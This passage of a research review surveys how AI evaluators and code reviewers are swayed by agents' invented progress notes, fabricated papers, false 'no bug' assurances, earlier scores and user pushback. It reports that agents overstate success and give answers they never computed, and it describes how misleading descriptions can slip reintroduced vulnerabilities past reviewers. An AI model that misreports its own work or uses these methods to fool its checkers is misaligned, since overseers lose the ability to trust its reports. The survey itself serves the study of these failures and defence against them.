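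A weakness of the labels is that another model, GPT-5, supplied the "true" outcome for 500 of the runs. The researchers compared GPT-5 with one human annotator on 50 runs and found perfect agreement, but the scores they report for two other candidate labellers imply that only two or four of those runs had succeeded. The check therefore barely tested whether GPT-5 mistakes successes for failures. Such mistakes would put successful runs in the failed group, where an evaluator's decision to accept them would wrongly count as an error. They seem unlikely to explain an effect as large as GPT-4o's, but they could matter for the smaller ones.

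### Whether weak vision is the cause

The evaluators may have relied on the agent's notes because they could not read the screenshots well. To test this, the researchers replaced every screenshot with a text caption written by GPT-5-mini and ran GPT-4o again.

| What GPT-4o received | Rise in false positive rate with invented progress | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 27.3 points | 41.8% |
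| Captions | 17.5 points | 32.7% |

About a third of the increase disappeared when GPT-4o could read the evidence as text captions, so weak vision may explain part of the effect. Even with captions, GPT-4o still accepted many failed runs. Evaluators with stronger visual reasoning, such as o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, were harder to sway.

The test could make vision look less important than it is, because a caption may leave out the one detail that contradicts the agent, such as which date is highlighted on a calendar. An evaluator that read the screenshots perfectly might therefore have done better than GPT-4o did with captions.

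### How the evaluators justified their verdicts

The researchers examined representative cases in which a correct rejection became an acceptance, mainly from Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. They found four recurring errors but did not count how often each one occurred.

An evaluator can trust the explanation over the evidence, as in the Beppu booking. It can also change what the task requires without saying so. One agent had to find cruises through the Suez Canal and list their durations, but it clicked through one operator's website, found nothing and stopped. Gemini first rejected the run because the agent had missed obvious places to look. After the notes described the search as exhaustive, Gemini decided that showing there were no such cruises was a valid outcome.

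Evaluators also mistook effort for completion. One agent had to summarise every viral vector in part of a catalogue of plasmids (small rings of DNA used in laboratories), but covered only four of about eight to ten. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the run as incomplete, then accepted it as "comprehensive" when the notes blamed an unstable web page for the agent's difficulties.

The last error is accepting an excuse in place of a result. An agent asked to find a hotel in Phuket with a kids' club failed to log in to a travel site and sent a message through the contact form instead. Gemini accepted this as a reasonable alternative, although the agent had not named a hotel.

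Some of these verdicts did not require a false statement. In a search for the highest price paid for a high-rise apartment in San Francisco's Mission Bay, the agent found only a $1.08 billion office sale and told the user that it was not an apartment. The researchers made the notes sound more confident but left this admission unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4 then changed its verdict from failure to success and praised the agent for recognising that it had found the wrong kind of building.

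More evidence would not necessarily have corrected such verdicts. In a search for a fishing charter in Jacksonville, Gemini detected from the screenshots that the agent had landed on a gambling site and run into connection errors. It also recorded that the agent had not found the information, but accepted the run because the agent had sent an enquiry to a charter company.

### Running commentary and newer evaluators

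The researchers rewrote the running commentary that accompanied each action, not the closing work report, and the two may have different effects. Invented progress in the commentary can mislead an evaluator at every step, whereas a work report makes its claims once. But an evaluator that receives only the work report has no screenshots to check it against. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a design that could separate these effects, in which evaluators judge some runs without the closing message and others without any of the agent's prose.

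The experiment also had a second model write the false commentary, so it doesn't show how often agents would write it without being told to. Agents do make false claims unprompted. Yang and colleagues found that coding agents overstated their success in work reports, and *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that recent agents gave answers they had never computed.

Evaluators still commonly receive the agent's reasoning. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer evaluators on AgentRewardBench, the source of 300 of the 800 runs, and every evaluator read up to 400 characters of reasoning for each step. By contrast, the evaluator in *EVIDENT* (2026) is not allowed to count the agent's thoughts as evidence unless the screen shows the same thing.

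Newer evaluators are more accurate on unaltered runs but still make many mistakes. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), the best evaluator was GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's Codex tool, which reached a balanced accuracy of 80.9% on long computer tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the evaluator judges correctly. The same model reached 68.6% when it judged the runs directly, without tools. Neither *AgentHorizon* nor *To Jev or Not to Jev* rewrote the reasoning. Accuracy was a poor guide to robustness among the older models, so the newer evaluators' scores don't show whether invented progress would still sway them.

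### Papers with no experiments behind them

An evaluator can check a web agent's false notes against screenshots. Reviewers usually receive a research paper without the raw data or logs, so they have much less to compare it with. Jiang and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if AI systems wrote papers and other AI systems reviewed them without human oversight.

Conferences have already adopted parts of this arrangement. According to *When AI reviews science* (2026), AAAI 2026 added one LLM-written review to two human reviews in the first round, and Agents4Science set out to have AI systems as both authors and referees. *BadScientist* won a best paper award at Agents4Science in 2025, and Jiang and colleagues later published it at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology.

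GPT-5 proposed 25 AI research topics for the fabricated papers. For each topic, a GPT-5 agent invented results without running any experiments, made figures from them and wrote a complete paper. The researchers repeated this four times per topic for each of six presentation styles, which gave about 100 papers per style. The agent knew nothing about the reviewers and got no feedback from them, so a submitter who could revise and resubmit might do better.

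Three models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, all since superseded) rated each paper, and the researchers averaged their overall ratings. To derive two pass marks for this average, they had the same models rate 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, sampled to match the conference's mix of scores and decisions. At a pass mark of 7, the models accept about the same share of real papers as the conference did (31.7%). At 6.667, the estimated chance that human reviewers accepted a passing real paper is at least 50%.

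| Emphasis of the fabricated paper | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.667 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Comparisons chosen to flatter the method | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished, consistent presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a hidden flaw | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
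| All five together | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

At the pass mark of 7, the reviewers accepted fabricated papers at least as often as real submissions in all six groups, and about twice as often when the fabricated papers reported extraordinary improvements. Those papers were also accepted most often at the lower pass mark, and their result there is the study's headline figure of 82%.

The two pass marks differ by only one point in the reviewers' combined score. Each reviewer gives a whole number, so an average of 6.667 means a total of 20 points and an average of 7 means 21. The difference between 67% and 82% therefore comes entirely from papers with exactly 20 points, which would have reached the higher mark with one more point from one reviewer.

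*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out that the 82% figure comes from AI review, not from acceptances at a real conference. The experiment shows that reviewers accept invented results and that some styles of presentation do better than others. It also has no honest version of each paper as a control, so it doesn't show how much a given paper gained from its inventions.

It is also unclear whether any reviewer could have done much better with only the text. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an audit by Luo and colleagues of hidden methodological failures in AI-produced research. Auditors were right 53.7% of the time when they saw only the manuscript, barely above the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced set. They were right 81.5% of the time when they had materials from the research process.

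Having the data helps only if the reviewer examines it. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), AI agents reviewed a manuscript that came with a fabricated dataset in which every result ended in the same digits. A person would easily notice this, but Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code was the only tested combination of model and agent software that did. The same model missed it when running in Hermes Agent.

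### Concerns that did not change the recommendation

Jiang and colleagues also found reviewers that raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still recommended acceptance. The researchers call this a concern–acceptance conflict. They used GPT-5 to flag reviews that raised an integrity concern, then counted how many of the papers had received an acceptance-level rating from the same reviewer.

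The published rates for o4-mini look alarming, at 100% for three of the six groups. But o4-mini rarely raised concerns, and those three figures rest on about four, two and five papers. Adding up the groups gives a steadier picture, with counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Reviewer | Papers with a concern | Of these, given an acceptance-level rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | About 179 | About 61 (34%) |
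| o4-mini | About 27 | About 22 (81%) |
| GPT-4.1 | About 22 | About 11 (50%) |

The result for o3 is the most reliable. o3 recommended about a third of the papers it had flagged for integrity concerns. Those concerns may still have had an effect, because o3 may have recommended a larger share of the papers it had not flagged. A written concern can also be mild, such as a request for missing evidence, which a human reviewer might reasonably make while recommending acceptance.

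Even so, the panel's decision depended only on the average of the overall ratings, so a reviewer's suspicion affected the outcome only if that reviewer lowered its own rating. When Jiang and colleagues told the reviewers to look for fabrication, detection improved only slightly.

Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, found a similar insensitivity with a more controlled design. They introduced flaws into the logic connecting a paper's results to its claims, then compared automatic reviews of the sound and flawed versions. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews. This is nearly the reverse of the Beppu experiment, in which the verdict changed even though the work stayed the same.

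Newer reviewers catch many errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in real papers, and Claude Opus 4.7 found 53% of those in astrophysics papers and 72% of those in machine-learning papers. In astrophysics, it found 79% of the numerical errors but only 21% of the faulty citations. These rates probably overstate how well the model would do against *BadScientist*'s papers, because an altered number in a real paper may contradict other numbers in it, whereas GPT-5 could make an invented study consistent throughout.

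*BadScientist* had no human reviewers for comparison, and human reviewers also miss fabrications. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1% of the total, cited sources that do not exist. AI reviewers can match or outdo people when they have access to each paper's source, its code and the wider literature. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, written by people and by AI reviewers with that access. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one for nearly half the papers. However, the study assessed only the quality of comments on genuine research. A reviewer can write good comments and still recommend a paper it has reason to doubt, as o3 did.

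## How the stated purpose of a code change alters its review

A pull request is a proposal to merge a change into a project's code. It shows the lines the author wants to add and remove, and GitHub's *Pull requests* says it also gives reviewers the context they need, including the author's description and the results of automated tests. A reviewer reads all this and approves or rejects the change.

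Code reviewers normally read the description of a change. In *Writing good CL descriptions* ("CL" is Google's term for a code change), Google asks authors to explain what they are changing and why, including decisions the code doesn't show. For example, if a pull request removes a size limit on uploaded files, a reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether the author meant to do that. *LAURA* (2025), a system that writes review comments, gives its language model the title and body of the pull request for the same reason. Redacting the description would remove this information.

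The author's purpose matters much less when the question is whether code has a security hole. If a program copies data without checking its length, an attacker can exploit the flaw regardless of what the author intended. Public records identify the vulnerable and repaired versions of a file, so researchers can test whether a description changes a verdict that should depend on the code.

The detection rate is the share of vulnerable code that an evaluator flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of repaired code that it flags. Security papers count a flag as a "positive", so they call these rates "recall" and "false positive rate". In those papers, the two terms do not refer to the shares of good and bad work that an evaluator accepts.

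### Telling the evaluator that the code is safe

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, tested six models on 497 files from open-source projects. Of the files, 247 contained a known vulnerability and 250 were repaired versions. Half the repairs changed five lines or fewer.

Each model judged every file under five sets of instructions, which made 14,910 queries. The task was always the same, but one set was neutral, two suggested weakly or strongly that the file had a bug, and two suggested weakly or strongly that it had none. The strong versions named the type of vulnerability.

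When the instructions strongly suggested that there was no bug, GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 3.6%, or from 240 files to 9. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 97.4% to 75.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 95.7% to 88.8%, but this drop was not statistically significant. Newer models have since replaced all six models tested.

A weak suggestion that the code was safe changed four models' detection rates by less than two points, but it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 68% to 15%. Suggesting a bug had little effect on most models, because they were already flagging almost every file, including the repaired ones. The table also includes false alarm rates, calculated as 100% minus the paper's published accuracy on repaired files.

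| Evaluator | Detection, neutral | False alarms, neutral | Difference (points) | Detection, told "no bug" | False alarms, told "no bug" | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 0.4 | 3.6% | 2.0% | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 0.0 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 1.6 | 53.8% | 49.2% | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 2.7 | 79.4% | 66.4% | 13.0 |
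| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 1.7 | 75.5% | 54.9% | 20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 7.7 | 88.8% | 71.2% | 17.6 |

### A higher threshold for raising an alarm

How often an evaluator flags code depends on how well it distinguishes vulnerable code from repaired code, which psychologists call discrimination, and on its threshold, which is how strong the signs of a vulnerability must be before it flags the code. Subtracting the rate at which it flags repaired code from the rate at which it flags vulnerable code gives a rough measure of discrimination.

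Telling the models there was no bug mostly raised their threshold for flagging a file. False alarms fell along with detection in all six models, and the gap between the two rates didn't shrink in any of them. GPT-4o-mini is the clearest case. Under neutral instructions, it flagged about 97% of files whether or not they had a bug, so its 97.2% detection rate wasn't a sign of skill. When told there was no bug, it flagged hardly any files of either kind.

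The plain difference can mislead, because it has to be small when a model flags nearly everything. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no judgments, offers a measure that allows for this:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, and a d′ of zero means no discrimination. Calculated from the published rates, d′ rises from 0.23 to 0.57 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.54 to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. By this measure, Opus hardly changed and Sonnet may have improved. GPT-4o-mini goes from 0.06 to 0.25, but the second figure is based on nine correct alarms and five false ones. One possible reason for an improvement is that the strong assurance included a type of vulnerability, which could have guided the model's search.

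Alexopoulos and colleagues checked the justification the models gave for every alarm on a vulnerable file. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the actual vulnerability in 42.4% of these alarms and Claude Opus 4.5 in 54.0%. With the strong assurance, the shares rose to 58.5% and 61.5%. Multiplying these shares by the number of alarms gives about 102 correctly identified vulnerabilities for Sonnet under neutral instructions and 109 with the assurance, and about 128 and 135 for Opus. The overall drop in alarms therefore came from alarms that the two models had raised for the wrong reason.

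A higher threshold can still do harm. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified only 8 of the 247 vulnerabilities when told there was no bug. It had probably identified at least 70 under neutral instructions, since no model gave a wrong reason for more than 71% of its alarms. A project relying on it would have lost nearly all of its useful warnings.

Some of the "false" alarms were also correct. The researchers examined 240 alarms on repaired files, and a quarter pointed to real bugs unrelated to the one repaired. For Claude Opus 4.5 the share was 57.5%, so its 88% false alarm rate makes it look much worse than it was. The comparison between conditions should still hold, because the two versions of a file usually differ by only a few lines, so an unrelated bug would normally be in both and raise both rates.

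The assurance in this experiment came from the evaluator's instructions, which its operator writes, and not from the submission. An evaluator has more reason to believe its operator than to believe a stranger who wants code merged, so detection might have fallen more than it would have with a submitter's description.

### Authors, stakes and earlier scans

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested a wider range of context, some of which a submitter could supply. They kept the code fixed and varied what the prompt conveyed about its author, the purpose of the review or the result of an earlier security check. Each kind of context had a reassuring and an alarming version, in two wordings. Eight models judged 435 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions in C and C++. They also judged 1,242 vulnerable functions in Java and 970 in Python, but without repaired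 versions, so those results show only how often the models detected vulnerabilities.

The purpose of the review had the strongest effect and moved all eight models in the expected direction. In one wording, the prompt stressed either the benefit of passing safe code or the harm of missing a vulnerability. The table gives the detection rate and then the false alarm rate for four of the models on the C and C++ functions. A few figures are calculated from other published figures.

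| Evaluator | Neutral | Benefit of passing safe code | Cost of missing a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% / 86% | 69% / 67% | 91% / 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% / 63% | 53% / 49% | 67% / 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% / 80% | 74% / 67% | 94% / 87% |
| Llama 3.3 | 52% / 49% | 11% / 7% | 46% / 44% |

Telling a model the result of an earlier check also changed its verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 61% of vulnerable functions when the prompt said an automated analysis had marked the code safe, and 89% when it said the analysis had marked the code vulnerable. Its false alarm rate also rose, from 51% to 84%. GPT-5.2's detection rate instead fell from 90% to 81% when the prompt called the code vulnerable.

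The code author's reputation had the weakest effect on average. Most models flagged less code when the prompt credited it to a respected author, but GPT-5.2 flagged slightly more when that author was a security expert. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no average change. However, 27 of its verdicts on the 435 vulnerable functions differed depending on whether the prompt credited the code to an expert or a novice, 12 in one direction and 15 in the other. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposite effects that cancel out, but a model whose verdicts vary from run to run could produce the same pattern.

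Context mattered more for vulnerabilities that are harder to recognise. Changing the author moved detection by about 17 points for flaws that require tracing what a program does, such as a division by zero, and by about 9 points for flaws with a familiar pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice. A shifting threshold would produce this difference if the harder cases lie closer to it.

Shahriar and colleagues compare the context to a volume knob that controls how readily a model flags code. Across 48 combinations of model, context and wording, each one-point change in detection came with a 0.994-point change in false alarms (correlation 0.965).

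This near-perfect match is weaker evidence than it looks. Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, mostly stayed between 49% and 55%, and guessing would give 50% on these paired functions. If a model flags vulnerable and repaired code about equally often in every condition, its two rates will move together, and its ability to tell the two kinds of code apart can hardly get worse.

The models with some skill are more informative, and the context may have slightly hurt their performance. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate was about 10 points above its false alarm rate under neutral instructions, but only about 4 points above it when the prompt named an expert author. The difference disappeared when the prompt stressed the consequences of missing a vulnerability. The drop to 4 points could be due to chance, but the drop to zero is harder to attribute to chance. Context did not raise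 detection by more than it raised false alarms in any of the 18 combinations tested on the three commercial models.

It is also debatable whether all of this counts as bias. Shahriar and colleagues argue that a model using an earlier "vulnerable" verdict sensibly would examine the code more closely without raising more false alarms on repaired functions. But, as with confident wording, a model might reasonably give the earlier verdict some weight when the code doesn't settle the question. It would then flag more vulnerable and repaired functions alike, because both came with the same verdict. The models' explanations are more troubling, though the sample is tiny. GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when the prompt credited them to a security expert, and correctly identified the flaw in two of them.

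All these models judged isolated functions and could give only a ten-word explanation, which may have limited their reasoning. When the researchers added similar signals to submissions in a simulated review system, many detections still disappeared. The losses were much larger in the five open models than in the three commercial ones.

### False assurances and false alarms

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) found that false reassurance did more damage than false warnings. The two effects should have been similar in size if context only moved a threshold. The study gave models notes in the style of a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Each note made a specific claim about a function, for example that a check protected a risky operation. The study compared false notes with true ones about the same operations, using 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions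 and eleven model configurations.

False assurances, which were notes claiming that a missing check was present, lowered detection by 11 points in one DeepSeek model and by 13 to 19 points in four of seven further models. False alarms, which were notes claiming that an existing check was missing, never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often. Liu and Gao fixed their hypotheses before repeating the test on the seven further models. On average, false assurances shifted verdicts towards their claim by 16 points more than false alarms did (95% confidence interval 10 to 24).

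A likely reason is that a false alarm is easier to refute than a false assurance. A model can refute a false alarm by finding the check in the code, but refuting a false assurance requires detecting that something is missing. Liu and Gao acknowledge that the size of the asymmetry also depends on how often the model flags code to begin with, since a model that already flags nearly everything can't flag much more in response to another alarm. The mere presence of a reassuring note can't explain the lost detections, because Liu and Gao compared false notes with true notes about the same operations.

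### Blunt assurances in deployed review tools

The experiments so far used bare models, but Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested Claude Code and CodeRabbit, two products that projects already use to review pull requests. They took 33 past vulnerabilities from 20 projects and submitted pull requests that undid the fixes to isolated copies of the projects' review systems. When the description only named the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 pull requests and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. The researchers traced CodeRabbit's three acceptances to a bug in its review system.

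They then added blunt assurances modelled on those of Moon and colleagues: claims that an expert wrote the code, claims that it was correct, and false descriptions of what it did. They tested all eight combinations of these on every vulnerability, for 264 tests in total. One combination has no claims, so 33 of the tests were presumably controls. Only one rejection became an acceptance, and CodeRabbit rejected that pull request in all five repeats. Chance could easily explain that one change, because the tools also accepted 4% to 8% of the plain versions on repeated review.

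The claims failed, often because the tools compared the description with the code and found that they disagreed. In one case, the reviewer concluded that "the change directly contradicts its stated purpose". Claims of expertise could also arouse suspicion. Claude Code remarked in one review that real security engineers wouldn't need to state their credentials in code comments. With plain descriptions, it had accepted only one pull request, and it rejected that one too when the description misstated what the change did.

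This result differs greatly from that of Moon and colleagues, who found that a comment declaring code correct raised acceptance in all six of their evaluators. The review tools used newer models and could search the whole project, and the submitted changes often visibly removed a protection. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered most. Evidence on how misleading comments affect newer models' judgments of code is also mixed. Liu and Gao cite a study by Thornton in which such comments had no significant effect on leading models across 100 samples, and another, *ALIBI*, in which false safety claims in comments helped vulnerable code escape detection.

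Descriptions tailored to the particular reviewer succeeded in nearly every case, so a tool that resists blunt assurances may still be swayed.

*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent evaluators on about 1,000 pull requests that each reintroduced a known vulnerability, varying the description while keeping the code the same. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected most of the pull requests under every kind of description, while the rejection rates of weaker models varied widely. Evaluators often caught false claims that they could check against the change, and were more likely to accept claims they couldn't check that way.

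Every pull request in this benchmark was harmful, so Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 could have done well either by being better at distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones or by being more ready to reject any change. Determining which would require also testing them on harmless changes with the same kinds of description.

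## Labels of revision, earlier scores and arguments after the verdict

Submitters often bring rejected work back to the evaluator. They may revise it first, and the evaluator may then learn that it is a revision, which attempt it is and what the last version scored. Or they may dispute the verdict without changing the work.

### A failing score from last time

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score the same 20 texts from 0 to 5 under three conditions. In the first, the evaluator saw only the task, the text and the rubric. In the second, it also saw a label calling the text a revision. The third added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and an earlier score. The tasks were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual questions, five of each. GPT-5.2 wrote the texts to be competent but unexceptional.

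The earlier score was random, so it was unrelated to the quality of the text. It was always below the acceptance mark of 4, because accepted work isn't resubmitted in the workflow the study imitates. The table compares the third condition with the first. Newer models have since replaced all eight evaluators.

| Evaluator | Change in average score | Change in share accepted (points) |
|---|---|---|
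| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically distinguishable from zero for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. It averaged 0.05 points for code reviews and about 0.3 for the other three kinds of text. The researchers collected more than 185,000 scores for only 20 texts, so the averages are precise for those texts but may not apply to others.

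In psychology, anchoring is the pull of a number on a later estimate, even when the number is irrelevant. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's classic demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the UN. Those who saw it stop at 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%.

GPT-4.1's scores for one piece of creative writing shifted in a similar way. The same text averaged 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision label, and 4.36 when the attempt number and earlier score were added. But an earlier score of 1.0 had nearly the same effect as one of 3.9, whereas people in the wheel experiment gave higher estimates after higher numbers. Every earlier score was a failing one, so GPT-4.1 may have reacted more to the implied rejection than to the number.

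The earlier score did affect GPT-4.1's grading of a summary about relativity, with each extra point raising the new score by about 0.27. The average fell from 4.25 without metadata to 3.82 with it, enough to turn a pass into a fail. The third condition added the earlier score and the attempt number together, so their effects can't be separated.

A genuine earlier score, like the result of an earlier security check, would deserve some weight, and the evaluators had no evidence that these scores were random. The experiment therefore shows that the second verdict isn't independent of the first. How much harm this does depends on how often the first verdict was wrong.

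The same researchers measured that harm with 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance, each with a human label. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these when it judged them afresh, 51 when a label marked them as revisions, and only 25 when it also saw the old, wrong classification. The older model had classified the other 219 items correctly, so the researchers gave each one a false earlier classification. GPT-4.1's accuracy on them fell from 76% to 68%. (An instruction to ignore the metadata helped with these items but not with the relativity summary.)

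A failing score mainly harms submitters who have fixed their work, or whose work was fine all along. A dishonest submitter who wants bad work accepted would prefer a false passing score, which Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test. Shahriar and colleagues' experiment with earlier security checks suggests that false passing scores might also sway an evaluator, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged far fewer vulnerable functions after a reassuring result than after an alarming one.

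Evaluators also respond when the work really changes. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), LLM reviewers rated 57 rejected papers again after revisions based on the first reviews. The average rating rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for papers written by LLMs and from 5.66 to 6.02 for papers written by people. Some of this rise may be regression to the mean, since papers rated unluckily low the first time tend to do better the second time even without changes.

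### Contesting the verdict

In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) studied disputes over an evaluator's verdict in which the work stays the same. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both since superseded, choose the better of two chatbot answers to each of 100 prompts, then sent a follow-up. In some follow-ups, they repeated the question or neutrally asked the evaluator to reconsider. In others, they challenged the verdict by expressing doubt, claiming that outside experts disagreed, or giving reasons to prefer a particular answer.

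Without a challenge, only two of 200 verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the question, and none changed after the neutral request. When the challenge favoured the answer that the evaluator had rejected, 49% of verdicts reversed. After the claim about experts, 74% reversed.

In a second version, the researchers picked the favoured answer regardless of the verdict, so about half the challenges supported the evaluator's verdict. Reversals fell to 19.4% overall and 31.7% for the claim about experts. The first version is closer to an appeal, because a submitter who disputes a rejection always argues against it.

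In the second version, the published figures imply that about 53 of the 116 reversals went towards the answer the argument supported and about 63 went away from it. The evaluators seem to have reacted to being challenged rather than to the argument itself. The same figures imply that only about 18% of the opposing challenges succeeded in this version, compared with 49% in the first, so the headline rate may depend heavily on how the researchers ran the test.

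Dutta and Moharir combine the two kinds of result in an Evaluation Robustness Score (ERS):

ERS = 1 − (α × PS + β × DS)

Persuasion susceptibility (PS) is the share of verdicts that change after a challenge. Directional steering (DS) is how much more often the evaluator ends up with the favoured answer after a challenge than after the neutral request, with negative differences counted as zero. The weights α and β add up to 1, and the researchers set both to 0.5.

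In the second version, PS is 0.194 and DS is zero, so the score is 1 − 0.097, or 0.903. In the first version, the favoured answer is always the rejected one, so every reversal is also a move towards the favoured answer. PS and DS are both 0.49, and the score is 0.51. The same two evaluators therefore look fairly robust or quite fragile depending on the version. A published ERS means little unless readers know which version produced it.

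The evaluators' stated confidence was not a useful predictor of which verdicts they would reverse. It was between 70 and 100 out of 100 for every verdict, including those they later reversed, and the average fell only from 89 to 82 after challenges. Disagreement between the two evaluators was a better predictor. They reversed 75% of verdicts on pairs where they had initially disagreed, compared with 43% where they had agreed, though they had disagreed on only 17 pairs.

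### Experts, reasons and plain insistence

Dutta and Moharir attribute the effect of the claim about experts to social pressure but leave the underlying cause open. The claim probably works partly because an evaluator can't check what unnamed experts think, whereas it can compare a reason with the two answers and find it weak. The code reviewers in *SEVRA-BENCH* were similarly better at resisting claims they could check against the code change than claims they couldn't. Deferring to experts is also easier to defend here than in most tasks, because human preference is the standard for a good chatbot answer, so real disagreement among experts would be relevant.

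Reasons could partly undo the effect. Over three successive challenges, 10% of verdicts differed from the original after the expression of doubt, 39% after the claim about experts and 19% after the reasons.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, repeated this kind of test on nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their tasks included judging whether a text was toxic and whether an AI had written it. A claim of expert authority changed about 20% of verdicts, no more than mild doubt or a counterargument did. A false claim that several independent reviewers disagreed changed about 27% after one turn. When another model adapted its arguments over ten turns, it changed 62% to 91% of verdicts, depending on the task.

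These rates are probably higher than an ordinary evaluator's, because the researchers selected items on which the models were likely to be uncertain. They also left extended reasoning off for the OpenAI and Claude models. Still, models newer than GPT-4o are susceptible to a challenge too. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 2% of its verdicts when the researchers merely repeated or reformatted the question, the lowest rate of the nine models, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure.

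Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested user rebuttals on multiple-choice questions, where it is clear whether a model is right to change its answer. Eight models, all since superseded, answered questions on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. Each model was then challenged with a different answer that another model had given to the same question. By design, about half the original answers were right, and whenever the original was wrong, the challenger's answer was right.

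The challenge was a user's reply written in one of several styles. For comparison, the models also judged the two answers side by side in a single prompt. The table shows averages over the eight models and excludes one style that summarised where the two answers diverged.

| How the model met the other answer | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, as an evaluator | 31% | 56% |
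| Formal reply with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| Formal reply with half the reasoning | 34% | 52% |
| Formal reply with no reasoning | 16% | 32% |
| Casual expression of doubt, naming the other answer | 43% | 65% |
| Flat assertion of the other answer | 76% | 93% |

More reasoning made the formal replies more persuasive, but an assertion with no reasons was more persuasive than any of them. This agrees with Dutta and Moharir's finding that reasons weren't the most effective challenge. However, the formal replies also asked the model to weigh the new material against its own analysis, and the assertion didn't. A model may have taken the assertion as a correction from the user it was supposed to adopt.

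Seven of the eight models adopted the other answer less often when they judged the two side by side than when a user replied with the same reasoning. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, one of Dutta and Moharir's two evaluators. The quality of the reasoning also mattered. When a separate model graded both sides, the challengers' reasoning was slightly better on average when they succeeded and clearly worse when they failed.

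### Explanations that follow the label

An evaluator that reverses its verdict usually writes a new explanation. Dutta and Moharir found that the old and new explanations overlapped by only 23%, which they interpret as rationalisation after the fact. But an explanation of the opposite choice would use different words even if the evaluator had found a real mistake.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) examined explanations more directly by asking five small open models to compare pairs of summaries and explain each choice. In the main experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same language model. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties.

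The researchers kept the summaries fixed and changed the labels beside them. One condition had no labels. In another, the labels attributed one summary to an LLM and the other to an older program that copies sentences from the source. The remaining conditions swapped those labels, replaced them with official-looking but meaningless badges, or showed swapped labels and then corrected them.

Without labels, the models chose the first summary 46% to 55% of the time, which is close to chance. When labels attributed that summary to an LLM, they chose it 75% to 100% of the time, and three of the five models chose it in all 1,000 pairs. Meaningless badges also produced lopsided choices. When the researchers corrected the swapped labels, the models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. The results for swapped labels alone are hard to use because the main text reports almost no bias towards the label,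 while the appendix reports a strong one.

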